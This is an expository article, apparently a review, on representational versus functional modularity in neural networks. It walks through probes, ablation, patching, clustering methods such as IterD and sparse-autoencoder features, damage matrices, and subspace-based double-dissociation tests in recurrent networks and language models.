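# Representational and functional modularity in neural networks

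## Activations, interventions and the two meanings of "module"

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Training sets the numbers in those steps, and no engineer decides beforehand which part will handle which job, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether a trained network has distinct parts. This is the question of modularity, and it has two versions that are easy to confuse.

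When a language model processes an exam question, a simple statistical classifier can use the numbers recorded inside the model to identify the question's subject. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) sorted questions into four subject groups, including a biomedical group that contained biology and a quantitative group that contained physics. A classifier of this type picked the right group more than 85% of the time. This means that biology and physics questions leave different traces inside the model, but it doesn't show that the model has a biology part that someone could remove without affecting physics. The same machinery could be producing both traces. In the models they examined, no single unit gave even 60% of its total response to one subject group.

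### What a transformer layer computes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers that may be several thousand entries long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe them as a shared channel, the residual stream: each layer takes the current vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back in. Write h for the vectors of all the tokens as they enter a layer. Leaving aside a rescaling operation, the layer performs two additions:

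h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FFN(h′)

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one, then adds the weighted sum of their transformed vectors to the token's own vector. This way, the vector for "it" can include information from the noun that "it" stands for. The feed-forward network, or FFN, works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

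Neurons sit in the feed-forward network. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its output for a single vector x as a sum with one term per neuron:

FFN(x) = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₘwₘ, where nᵢ = g(x · vᵢ)

Neuron i multiplies the incoming vector x entry by entry with a fixed pattern vᵢ and adds up the products. It then applies a simple function g to the total. In the original transformer, g replaces negative values with zero. The result, nᵢ, is the neuron's activation on that input, and a large activation means that x closely matches the pattern. The neuron adds its output vector wᵢ, scaled by nᵢ, to the residual stream.

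The entries of vᵢ and wᵢ are weights, which stay fixed after training, whereas activations change with the input. An observation such as "this neuron responds to biology questions" is about activations. Deleting part of the model means changing its weights or doing something equivalent, such as holding a neuron's activation at zero on every input.

In a dense model, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 replaces that network with many small ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The experts look like modules on a diagram of the architecture, but experiments are needed to determine whether training gives them separate jobs.

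### Neurons and subspaces

Many neurons do not stand for just one thing, and Barez and colleagues describe some that respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection. One popular explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share dimensions. They still class this as a hypothesis, because neurons can respond to several concepts even when the model has enough dimensions for all of them.

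Researchers also study combinations of neurons. The activations on a given input form a single point in a space with one axis for each neuron. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of neurons, and a subspace is a set of such directions. Neither has to line up with any neuron's axis.

Suppose two neurons have activations 5 and 1, and the later layers use only their sum, 6, for one job and only their difference, 4, for another. Setting the first neuron to zero changes the sum to 1 and the difference to −1, which disrupts both jobs. Removing the sum direction instead turns the activations into 2 and −2. The sum is then zero but the difference is still 4, so the first job loses its input and the second is unaffected. A search for specialised neurons would find none here, even though the two computations are separate.

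Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found an arrangement of this kind in small recurrent networks, which process an input step by step with the same weights at each step. The networks had learned several laboratory tasks, including responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. In one type of network, switching off the neurons that seemed to specialise in one of these two tasks impaired other tasks so much that the effect was not selective, whereas removing a suitable subspace impaired mainly the task it supported.

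Ferrando and colleagues explain why single neurons still deserve attention. If a network only multiplied activations by weights, one could rotate the activations of one layer, undo the rotation in the next, and get the same output, so no axis would be more likely to be meaningful than any other. The function g breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has no such function, so concepts there may lie along any direction.

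### Observing activations and intervening on them

The classifier in the biology example is a linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged. A researcher runs the model on questions with known subjects, records the activations, and fits a formula that predicts the subject from a weighted sum of the activations. If the probe is accurate on new questions, the activations contain information about the subject that a weighted sum can extract. Clustering also leaves the model unchanged, but it doesn't use subject labels. An algorithm groups activations by similarity, and the researcher then checks whether the groups correspond to topics.

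Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could work out the word they spell from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of the word. Following a common philosophical account, they say that a pattern of activation represents a feature only if it meets three conditions. The pattern must carry information about the feature, it must influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and the model must be able to get the feature wrong. A standard probe tests only the first of these conditions.

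To learn whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change something inside it and observe the output. The simplest change is ablation, which removes the contribution of chosen neurons or directions. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the usual methods: setting the activations to zero, setting them to their average over many inputs, or replacing them with the values they took on some other input. The choice of method matters because zero can lie far outside a neuron's normal range, in which case some of the damage comes from the unusual value rather than the missing information. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites recent work in which the result of an intervention also depended on the performance measure and the comparison inputs.

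Patching can give more specific information than ablation. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations. With Germany in place of France, the model answers "Berlin". The researcher then repeats the Germany run but overwrites one component's activations with those stored from the France run. If the answer switches to "Paris", that component carries information that decides which capital the model names. Ablating the component would have shown only that performance depends on it.

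Interventions provide stronger evidence than probes, but they can also mislead. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* cites two examples. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a subspace can change behaviour by activating a dormant pathway, one that does not normally carry the feature. Hase and colleagues found that where an intervention locates a fact in a language model does not predict which layer is best to edit. Barez and colleagues conclude more generally that identifying a mechanism, even with causal evidence, does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

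### Two notions of modularity

Representational modularity is the degree to which a network's activations group by domain, where a domain is a class of inputs or tasks, such as biology questions, Spanish text or arithmetic. The natural evidence for it comes from probing and clustering activations. Functional modularity is the degree to which the network's computations are both causally separable and independently replaceable. Observing activations is not enough to establish functional modularity, because separability and replaceability both concern what happens after the network is changed.

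Two computations are causally separable if a researcher can damage either one without damaging the other. This test, called double dissociation, comes from the study of brain injuries. If switching off some neurons ruins a model's ability to do physics but not its grammar, physics may just be the more fragile skill. The researcher can rule that out by finding other neurons that, when switched off, ruin grammar but not physics.

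*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an example in which Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answers a question about what heat and ageing do to a rubber band. When the neurons most important for language tasks were set to zero, the answer had the physics right (a weaker pull, a less complete return to length) but was full of grammatical mistakes. When the physical-reasoning neurons were set to zero instead, the answer was in well-formed English but reached wrong conclusions. The example illustrates a double dissociation, but it is weak evidence by itself because it covers only one question. A proper test requires a damage matrix, which records the loss in every domain for each part ablated.

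Independent replaceability is a stronger requirement, met only if someone can remove, retrain or swap one part without changing the rest. Engineers usually want this from modules. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) starts from that engineering tradition, in which people can analyse and debug subsystems separately and recombine them for new tasks. Ablation tests only what happens when a part is missing, so a network might pass every ablation test and still have no replaceable parts. A replacement has to work with the vectors that earlier layers supply, and whatever it adds to the residual stream has to suit later layers that were trained alongside the old part.

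The difference matters in practice. If activations group by topic, someone can inspect a model to detect, for example, when a conversation turns to a certain topic. Removing what the model has learned about that topic requires a part that can be removed without breaking anything else, and editing it safely requires a part that can be changed without altering the rest.

### What different authors mean by "functional"

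The original papers use these words in other senses. *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025) observes that AI research has no well-defined notion of a neural module. The adjective "functional" causes the most confusion.

Lange and colleagues divide research on modularity by what it examines. Work on structural modularity examines the weights, looking for groups of units with many connections inside the group and few to the outside. Work on functional modularity examines activations and the information in them, so a study that clusters neurons by how they respond to inputs counts as functional even if it involves no ablation. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) uses the term in the same way, computing a "functional modularity" score from the correlations between neurons' activities.

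Saha and colleagues use "functionally modular" for nearly the opposite kind of evidence. They call a network functionally modular if ablating one subspace impairs one computation and spares another, and ablating a second subspace does the reverse. They treat selectivity, meaning how much more strongly a neuron responds to one domain than to others, as only a proxy for this test. They apply the test to their recurrent networks, but for vision and language models they measured which inputs lie close together within each subspace, and they name behavioural tests as a natural next step. By their own definition, then, the language-model results only suggest functional modularity.

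The disagreement matters because the two kinds of evidence can pick out different groups of neurons. Lange and colleagues trained 249 small networks to classify handwritten digits and grouped the neurons of each layer in two ways. Upstream similarity grouped neurons by how they respond to inputs, and downstream similarity grouped them by how small changes in the neurons would affect the output or the training error. Different upstream measures mostly agreed with one another, as did different downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the upstream and downstream groupings, even though both are called modules. Lange and colleagues concede that digit recognition may not have a modular solution to find. Their downstream measures also calculate sensitivity without actually damaging the network.

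From here on, "functional modularity" has the narrow sense of causal separability together with independent replaceability. This is stricter than Saha and colleagues' usage, since a double dissociation establishes only causal separability. Lange and colleagues would call groupings based on how neurons respond to inputs functional, but here such groupings count as evidence of representational modularity when they line up with domains. Lange and colleagues' downstream groupings fall in between, because they can be used to identify neurons that might matter together for the output, but an ablation is still needed to confirm that they do.

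## Representational modularity: activations that group by topic

Activations group by domain when two inputs from the same domain usually produce more similar activations than two inputs from different domains. Representational modularity is the strength of this grouping. It depends on the domains chosen, where in the network the activations come from, and the similarity measure. A layer could be highly modular for English and Spanish text but barely modular for biology and chemistry questions. Some measures compare inputs and others compare neurons, and they can give different results for the same network.

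### Comparing inputs

A linear probe for four subjects computes a weighted sum of the activations for each subject and picks the subject with the highest sum. Its accuracy on new questions measures how well the subjects separate. Random guessing gives 25%, but always naming the most common subject does better if the groups are unequal. More than 40% of the questions in Armstrong and colleagues' pool were elementary science, so with that mix, always guessing elementary science would be right more than 40% of the time. Their probe's accuracy of more than 85% is well above this.

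Researchers can also measure grouping by how close activations are to each other, often using cosine similarity. This multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Researchers average it over all pairs of inputs from the same domain and over all pairs from different domains. The more the same-domain average exceeds the different-domain average, the stronger the grouping.

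One can also find each input's nearest neighbours and count how many share its domain. Saha and colleagues did this for vision models, using a test set in which every picture had the same scene as 99 others and the same artistic style as a different 99. They report that scene and style occupy separable subspaces, so the same activations can group by scene along some directions and by style along others.

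Distances can miss a grouping that a probe finds. A probe is trained to find the directions that separate the domains, while an ordinary distance counts every direction, including those unrelated to the domains. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The researchers took pairs of words, such as a country and its capital, and expected the difference between the two activation vectors to be similar for all pairs with the same relation. In the model's earliest layer, these differences varied mainly with word length. The pairs formed much tighter clusters by relation once the researchers removed such irrelevant directions.

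### The domain share of a neuron

To find out whether individual neurons prefer a domain, Armstrong and colleagues use the domain share. For each neuron and domain, they average the absolute size of the neuron's activation over all tokens and inputs. The share for domain d is then

share(d) = M(d) / (M(1) + M(2) + … + M(K))

where M(d) is the neuron's average on domain d and K is the number of domains.

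Suppose a neuron's average activation is 1.3 on biology questions, 0.4 on physics, 0.2 on history and 0.1 on law. Dividing each average by the total of 2.0 gives shares of 0.65 for biology, 0.20 for physics, 0.10 for history and 0.05 for law. A neuron with no preference would have a share of 0.25 for each subject.

Armstrong and colleagues count a neuron as strongly selective if its largest share is above 0.60. With four domains, such a neuron responds more than 4.5 times as strongly to its preferred domain as to the average of the other three. No neuron reached this level for academic subjects. In each of the three models, 99% of neurons had a largest share of at most 0.388, a preference of about 1.9 to 1. The researchers excluded the 0.1% of neurons with the highest overall activity because these are active on everything and removing them harms every domain.

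A share means little without the list of domains used to calculate it. With only two domains, a share of 0.60 would mean a preference of just 1.5 to 1. Merging or splitting domains also changes the result. For example, a neuron might average 1.2 on both biology and chemistry and 0.1 on each of three other subjects. If biology and chemistry count as one biomedical domain, the neuron's share for that domain is 0.80. If they count separately, its largest share is 0.44.

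The share also uses only averages, so it doesn't show whether a neuron with the same average on two tasks stays constant during one and varies a great deal during the other. Saha and colleagues therefore use fractional task variance, a measure from Yang and colleagues that compares how much each task contributes to the variation in a neuron's activity. They applied it to the opposite-direction and stronger-stimulus tasks in their recurrent networks. In networks whose neurons used softplus, a smooth function with no upper limit, 74% of neurons specialised in one of the two tasks. In networks that used tanh, which keeps every activation between −1 and 1, only 30% did.

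### Decoding a domain from weakly tuned neurons

A domain can be easy to decode even if no neuron has much of a preference for it. Suppose a model has 10,000 neurons, and each neuron's activation averages 1.1 on biology questions and 1.0 on physics, history and law questions. Every neuron's share for biology is 1.1/4.1, or about 0.27, barely above the 0.25 of a neuron with no preference. If each activation also varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 1, a guess between biology and physics based on a single neuron would be right about 52% of the time.

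The sum of all 10,000 activations averages 11,000 on biology questions and 10,000 on the others. If the neurons vary independently, the standard deviation of the sum is only 100, because most of the individual ups and downs cancel out. The two averages are ten standard deviations apart, so a cut-off at 10,500 almost never misclassifies a question.

Real neurons do not vary independently, so adding them up helps less than this. But a probe can give more weight to the more informative neurons, and even the smallest model that Armstrong and colleagues studied, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, has 250,880 neurons. They found high probe accuracy but no selective neurons, as one would expect if many neurons each carried a little information about the subject.

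The measures can also disagree in the other direction. A single neuron active only on biology questions would make biology easy to decode but would hardly change the distances between inputs in a space with thousands of other dimensions.

### Clustering neurons by co-activation

Co-activation clustering puts neurons together if they tend to be active on the same inputs. Lange and colleagues measure this with the covariance between two neurons' activations, which is large when they rise and fall together. They then look for the grouping with the highest modularity score, Q, a quantity from network science:

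Q = (fraction of all similarity that lies within groups) − (fraction expected by chance)

If two groups each account for half of the total similarity, half of it would fall within groups by chance. If 80% actually falls within groups, Q is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

A high Q does not necessarily mean that the groups do different jobs. Lange and colleagues found that dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step, raised Q more than the other forms of regularisation they tried. They attribute this to redundancy, because dropout made the neurons in each group behave like near-copies of one another. Linking co-activation groups to domains also requires checking which inputs activate them.

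### IterD and its "function modules"

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, group neurons and texts at the same time. They start with a table that has a row for each neuron in the model and a column for each text. Each entry is the neuron's average activity over the text's tokens, scaled to make neurons comparable. Their method, IterD (iterative decoupling), divides the neurons and the texts into K groups each, and pairs each group of neurons with a group of texts. They call each pair a function module. Every neuron and every text must belong to exactly one module.

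IterD tries to maximise the product of two quantities:

L = ξ × B

Here ξ is the average entry over all pairs of a neuron and a text in the same module. It is high when neurons are active on the texts in their own module. B is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, where a module's size is its number of neurons times its number of texts. B prevents the method from making one huge module and several tiny ones. Two modules of 100 neurons and 100 texts each give B = 10,000. If one module instead has 190 of each and the other has 10 of each, B drops to about 200.

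The search begins with a rough grouping from a standard clustering method. IterD then holds the text groups fixed and moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest L. Next it holds the neuron groups fixed and does the same for the texts. It repeats both steps until nothing moves. Because it moves only one neuron or text at a time, it can stop at a grouping that is good but not the best possible.

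Yu and colleagues applied IterD to three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using texts from a collection of instructions. When the largest model was split into ten modules, IterD scored about 50% higher on L than the best of five standard clustering methods. This is a weak test because IterD was built to maximise L. A heatmap of the same ten modules shows each group of neurons most active on its own texts, but IterD searches for this pattern, so some of it would appear even if the modules had no meaning.

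In a second, more informative test, they reduced each text to K numbers, the average activity of each group of neurons. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the text's category, such as mathematics or translation, from these numbers. With ten modules in the largest model, a logistic classifier was right 75% of the time using IterD's groups and 73% using those from the best standard method. With fifteen modules, the figures were 82% and 79%. The groups clearly carry information about the category, but ordinary clustering captures almost as much of it, so IterD's exact boundaries matter less than the high accuracy might suggest.

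The modules also seem to match recognisable topics. Yu and colleagues used language models to summarise the texts that activated each module most, and named the modules from those summaries. In the 3-billion-parameter model, programming, mathematics and writing appeared at every number of modules they examined. When they increased the number from ten to twenty, a writing module split into creative, formal and professional writing.

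None of the experiments in the main paper switches a group off. The evidence consists of the objective, the classifier, similarities between texts and the names of the groups, all of which come from observing the model as it runs. The modules don't overlap because the method assigns each neuron to only one. Yu and colleagues introduce this rule as a simplification and note that a neuron may take part in other modules too. They also conclude that information retrieval requires only lower-layer processing, but their evidence is the number of that module's neurons in each layer. Testing which layers the task requires would involve disabling some of them.

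### Clusters of sparse-autoencoder features

Another line of work looks for topic clusters among features, which are directions in activation space. To find them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of directions from a long list:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The directions d and the offset b are the same for every input, and only the coefficients f change. There are more directions than entries in x, but the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct x with as few nonzero coefficients as possible. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one recognisable thing, and features do tend to be easier to interpret than neurons.

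Li and colleagues studied about 16,000 features from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, of which around 41 were active at a time. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and counted how often each pair of features was active in the same 256-token stretch. They grouped the features using only these counts, then checked whether features in the same group also pointed in similar directions. When they asked for two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. When they asked for three, the prose group split in two, with one part active on short messages and dialogue and the other on scientific papers.

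The match between co-occurrence and direction was 954 standard deviations above the level Li and colleagues got from shuffled labels, far too strong to be luck. A classifier that predicted a feature's group from its direction beat one that used random directions by 74 standard deviations. But with this many features, even a modest match can be very unlikely to arise by chance, so these numbers do not measure how cleanly the groups separate. Li and colleagues call the groups functional because their features are active together, and leave open why the structure forms.

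Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) propose an answer in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained an autoencoder only to compress and reproduce lists of words. Each list recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage, but not their order. When the network compressed each list into 200 numbers, the words still formed clusters by meaning, including one for sports and one for proper names. The clusters weakened when the network could use 800 numbers, and returned when training penalised large weights.

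Related words cluster because they help to reconstruct one another. Each word has a direction, and the network estimates whether "Christmas" was in the passage by adding up contributions from all the words present. If "December" points in a similar direction, its presence raises the estimate for "Christmas", which is usually right because the two words often occur together. Earlier toy models mostly used independent features, which spread out evenly, though *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had already reported that correlations distort this arrangement and can merge features. Prieto and colleagues suggest that this effect also helps explain the clusters in language models, but their autoencoder is much simpler than a language model.

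In another example, the geometry does come from a computation. They trained a small network to output the direction from one US city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than any other two, yet the network's representations of the cities were arranged like a map. Removing the map coordinates from these representations cut accuracy from 98% to 22%, while removing everything else left it at 93%. This shows that the network needed the coordinates, which a picture of the arrangement could not have shown.

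Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, intervened on groups of features in Gemma 2 2B. They linked features in neighbouring layers whose activations were very highly correlated across the tokens of a prompt, ignoring features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text. The linked features formed groups for particular concepts, such as China, and for relations, such as "capital city of". When they suppressed the China group and boosted the Nigeria group on a prompt about China's capital, the model answered "Abuja". Replacing one concept with another in this way worked 96% of the time for facts about countries, 75% for translating words and 48% for tasks such as giving a verb's past tense.

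So co-activation can lead researchers to groups that affect the output, but most of the groups it produced had little effect. For a typical prompt, only two or three changed the model's predictions much when Deng and colleagues ablated them. For the country facts, they also used ablation results to choose which groups to keep, so clustering alone did not identify the useful groups. A group for China is also much narrower than a topic such as geography.

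### Ordinary causes of topic clusters

Vocabulary alone can produce a topic cluster. A network could assign each word a random vector and do nothing except average the vectors of the words in a question. Biology questions share words such as "cell" and "enzyme", so their averages would lie closer to one another than to those of history questions. A probe could learn to tell the two subjects apart even though the network does the same calculation on every question.

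Text format is another possible cause. Code has brackets and indentation that prose lacks, and exam questions from different sources can differ in length and wording. All of Armstrong and colleagues' elementary-science questions came from two datasets, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, while the questions on other subjects came from MMLU. A probe could have recognised some of the elementary-science questions by their phrasing. This would not help it distinguish biomedical questions from history questions, which both came from MMLU.

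A document's style often correlates with its subject. The feature groups that Li and colleagues found in English text separate dialogue from scientific papers, which differ in sentence length, formality and layout as well as subject. Their method counts features as occurring together if they are active anywhere in the same 256 tokens, so it groups features for a paper's subject with features for academic prose.

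The answer format can also affect how activations cluster. In a pilot experiment, Armstrong and colleagues gave the models complete multiple-choice questions and recorded the activations at the last token. These clustered by the letter the model was about to choose rather than by the question's content. If C happened to be the correct answer more often in one subject than in another, a cluster for the letter C could be mistaken for a subject cluster. The researchers therefore recorded activations on the question text without the answer choices, which removes the letters but leaves differences in vocabulary and wording.

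### What a topic cluster establishes

A cluster produced by vocabulary or style still contains information about the topic. If a probe can read the topic from the residual stream at some layer, that information is available to later layers. Like a probe, a feed-forward neuron starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, so a neuron with the right weights could also detect the topic, setting aside the rescaling before the layer.

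Where the activations came from limits what we can conclude from these results. Many studies average activations over all the tokens of a question, but a feed-forward neuron receives one token's vector at a time. If the information is spread over several tokens, attention has to combine it before a neuron can respond to it. Yu and colleagues' groups combine neurons from every layer, so their classifier's accuracy doesn't show which layer first makes the category available.

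A probe cannot show whether later layers use the information it detects. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router's choice of experts is a kind of clustering of token vectors, so the grouping directly affects which weights process each token.

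## Causal separability: damaging one computation while sparing another

To find out whether two computations are causally separable, a researcher damages several parts of the network in turn and measures every ability of interest each time. The results go into a damage matrix. Its rows are the parts ablated, its columns are the domains tested, and each entry is the performance lost:

damage(part, domain) = performance of the intact network − performance with the part ablated

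### Reading a damage matrix

The table below contains three invented matrices for a model with two groups of neurons, A and B. The entries are losses in percentage points.

| Pattern | Neurons ablated | Arithmetic | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | Group A | 40 | 2 |
| | Group B | 3 | 35 |
| Flat | Group A | 20 | 19 |
| | Group B | 21 | 20 |
| One-sided | Group A | 40 | 3 |
| | Group B | 4 | 5 |

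In the diagonal matrix, removing group A ruins arithmetic and barely affects grammar, while removing group B does the reverse, so the two computations are separable. In the flat matrix, removing either group damages arithmetic and grammar about equally, so each computation seems to rely on both groups. Dividing the neurons differently might still separate them, because a damage matrix only covers the parts that someone chose to ablate.

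The one-sided matrix is a single dissociation. Group A matters a lot for arithmetic and very little for grammar, but neither group shows the reverse pattern. As in the earlier physics and grammar example, arithmetic may just be the more fragile skill. Suppose both tasks use the same pool of neurons, and arithmetic fails after losing 10% of the pool while grammar fails only after losing 50%. Removing 20% of the pool would then ruin arithmetic and spare grammar.

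With a pool like this, no amount of damage could ruin grammar and spare arithmetic, so a double dissociation rules it out.

### Where double dissociation comes from

In the nineteenth century, the physician Paul Broca had patients who could no longer speak but still understood language, while Carl Wernicke's patients could produce only jumbled speech and had lost their understanding. Post-mortems showed that the two groups had damage in different areas of the brain. Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955. Neuropsychologists have to work with whatever injuries their patients have, but researchers studying an artificial network can choose the damage, undo it and try again.

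A double dissociation shows that each of two tasks needs something the other can do without, though the tasks may still have a lot in common. Yang and colleagues (2019) found an example in recurrent networks of 256 neurons, which they trained on 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments. Two of these tasks presented stimuli in two sensory channels at once. One required a decision about the first channel, and the other a decision about the second.

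Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons by how much their activity varied in each task. When they silenced the neurons that varied mainly in the first-channel task, the network failed that task but could still do the other. Silencing the neurons for the second-channel task had the reverse effect. A third group varied equally in both tasks, and silencing it harmed every decision-making task. The network apparently had separate neurons for selecting the right input and shared neurons for making the decision.

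### Comparing with randomly chosen neurons

Removing any large set of neurons can harm some of a network's abilities more than others, so researchers need to compare removing selected neurons with removing random ones. Suppose a researcher ablates the 1,000 neurons most selective for physics, and the model loses 15 points on physics questions and 6 on history questions. If ablating random sets of 1,000 neurons lowers the scores by an average of 14 points on physics and 6 on history, then removing the selected neurons did only one point of extra damage to physics. Most of the gap between the two subjects arises because the model's physics performance is more sensitive to ablation in general.

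If the random sets had cost 2 points on each subject, the extra damage would have been 13 points on physics and 4 on history, and the name given to the selected neurons would be accurate. The random sets need to be the same size as the selected set because damage usually grows with the number of neurons removed. Repeating the ablation with different random sets shows how much the loss varies by chance. The comparison can still be biased if the selected neurons are unusually active, which is one of several ways ablation can mislead.

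### Tasks that share a computation

Large damage matrices can have blocks of cells where the small invented ones have single cells. When Yang and colleagues ablated clusters of neurons, the ablations impaired sets of tasks that shared an ingredient. Ablating one cluster, for example, impaired the whole family of tasks that require a response in the direction opposite to a stimulus.

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, explain why this happens. They trained similar networks on 15 tasks, some of which required remembering a direction and responding later. In these tasks, the network's activity settled into one of a ring of stable states, each corresponding to a direction. During the wait, the ring lay in dimensions of activity that don't affect the output. When the signal to respond arrived, the ring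 rotated so that the remembered direction could affect the output.

Ablating one cluster impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. Driscoll and colleagues found that the damage markedly changed the network's stable states during the response period but not while the stimulus was on. The cluster supported one step that several tasks shared. The separable parts of these networks therefore correspond to computations, and only roughly to tasks.

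*Decoding the Enigma* (2023) presents a similar matrix of clusters and tasks for networks trained on tests of working memory, but uses a milder form of damage. The researchers cut a cluster's connections to the classifiers that produce the answers rather than silencing the cluster, so it could still influence other neurons. The matrix therefore shows which answers depend directly on a cluster, but could miss a cluster's indirect effects through other clusters.

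### Neurons, rotations and linear maps

Whether a network counts as separable can depend on what the researcher is allowed to ablate. Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different settings and found that the activation function, which turns a neuron's total input into its activation, had the largest effect on clustering. More than 80% of the networks with softplus or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, formed more than five clusters of neurons. About 80% of those with tanh, or a version of tanh without negative values, formed the minimum of two.

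Driscoll and colleagues concluded that tanh networks also have clusters, but that these are "not aligned to unit axes", meaning that they do not correspond to sets of neurons. Their explanation is that computations that might interfere with each other tend to end up in subspaces at right angles. Two patterns of activity are at right angles if multiplying them neuron by neuron and adding up the products gives zero. When activations cannot be negative, no product can be negative, so the total is zero only if no neuron is active in both patterns. This pushes the computations onto different neurons. Tanh allows negative activations, so the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles even though each uses both neurons.

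Saha and colleagues turn this idea into a hierarchy with three levels. They take the vector h of a network's activations, multiply it by a matrix Q, and divide the result into three blocks:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest)

The block z_A should support task A and z_B task B, with everything else in z_rest. Ablating task A's block means setting z_A to zero and using the inverse of Q to convert the result back into activations. If nothing is set to zero, Q and its inverse cancel out and the network runs as before. The levels differ in which matrices they allow for Q.

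At the neuron level, Q may only reorder the neurons, so the two tasks must use disjoint sets of them. At the next level, Q may be a rotation, so the tasks can use subspaces such as the sum and difference of two neurons. At the most permissive level, Q may be any invertible linear map that does not distort the space too much. Each level includes the one before it, so a network that is separable by neurons is separable at all three levels, but a network that is separable at a later level may not be separable by neurons.

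A small example shows what the third level adds. Suppose two neurons have activations 3 and 1, and one job uses only the first neuron while another uses the sum, 4. Setting the first neuron to zero harms both jobs, because the sum falls to 1. A linear map can instead use the first neuron and the sum as its two coordinates, which gives (3, 4). Setting the first coordinate to zero and converting back gives activations of 0 and 4, so the first job loses its input but the sum is still 4. Setting the second coordinate to zero gives activations of 3 and −3, which removes the sum and leaves the first neuron unchanged. No rotation can provide both coordinates, because the directions the two jobs use are not at right angles.

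The limit on distortion applies to the condition number, which is the ratio of the map's largest stretch in any direction to its smallest. A rotation stretches nothing, so its condition number is 1. Without a limit, a map could greatly magnify a direction in which the network has almost no activity.

### The test on Anti and DM1

Saha and colleagues trained 256-neuron networks on 11 of Yang and colleagues' tasks, and the networks exceeded 95% accuracy on every task. For their main test, they chose the opposite-direction task (Anti) and the stronger-stimulus task (DM1), which share no computation.

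They found Q by recording activations during both tasks and training Q together with two simple read-outs. One read-out had to produce the correct Anti response from z_A alone, and the other the correct DM1 response from z_B alone. They then ran the network on 500 new trials of each task, setting one block to zero at every time step.

They summarise the resulting damage matrix with a double dissociation index:

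DDI = smaller intended loss − larger collateral loss

An intended loss is the drop in accuracy on the task that an ablation targets, and a collateral loss is the drop on the other task. Negative results count as zero. In the invented diagonal matrix, the intended losses are 0.40 and 0.35 and the collateral losses are 0.02 and 0.03, so the index is 0.35 − 0.03 = 0.32. The index is 0 for the flat matrix and only 0.01 for the one-sided one, because a large intended loss on one task cannot make up for a small one on the other.

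| Level | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The table's neuron-level scores use groups chosen by how much each neuron's activity varied in the two tasks. A search for a better grouping raised the tanh score only to 0.08. The linear map's score of 0.47 means the smaller intended loss exceeded the larger collateral loss by 47 percentage points.

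An index of 1 would require accuracy to fall from 100% to zero, but even a network that responded in random directions would be right 20% of the time, because a response counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target. A score of 0.73 is therefore close to what complete loss of each task, with no effect on the other, would produce.

The exact values are uncertain. In softplus networks, the linear map scored slightly below the rotation even though every rotation is an allowed linear map, so the search does not always find the best solution. The linear scores of 0.70 and 0.47 are the highest among the subspace sizes and distortion limits that Saha and colleagues tried. During training, they saved whichever version of Q looked most selective on a rough estimate of the damage. They report no range for these scores across separately trained networks. These problems are unlikely to turn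 a true zero into 0.47, but that figure is probably somewhat too high.

### Could a flexible map manufacture modules?

A matrix Q for 256 neurons contains 65,536 numbers. With so many numbers to adjust, training might be able to split any network into two parts that pass the test, and the modules would then be a product of the method. Saha and colleagues address this objection in their appendix.

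Part of their answer is that the ablation scores come from trials that were not used to fit the map, and the original network has to carry out the task with the block missing. The limit on distortion also restricts the map, although this limit can be loose. In similar experiments on a vision model, some maps reached condition numbers of around 10,000, but the separation also appeared at much lower values.

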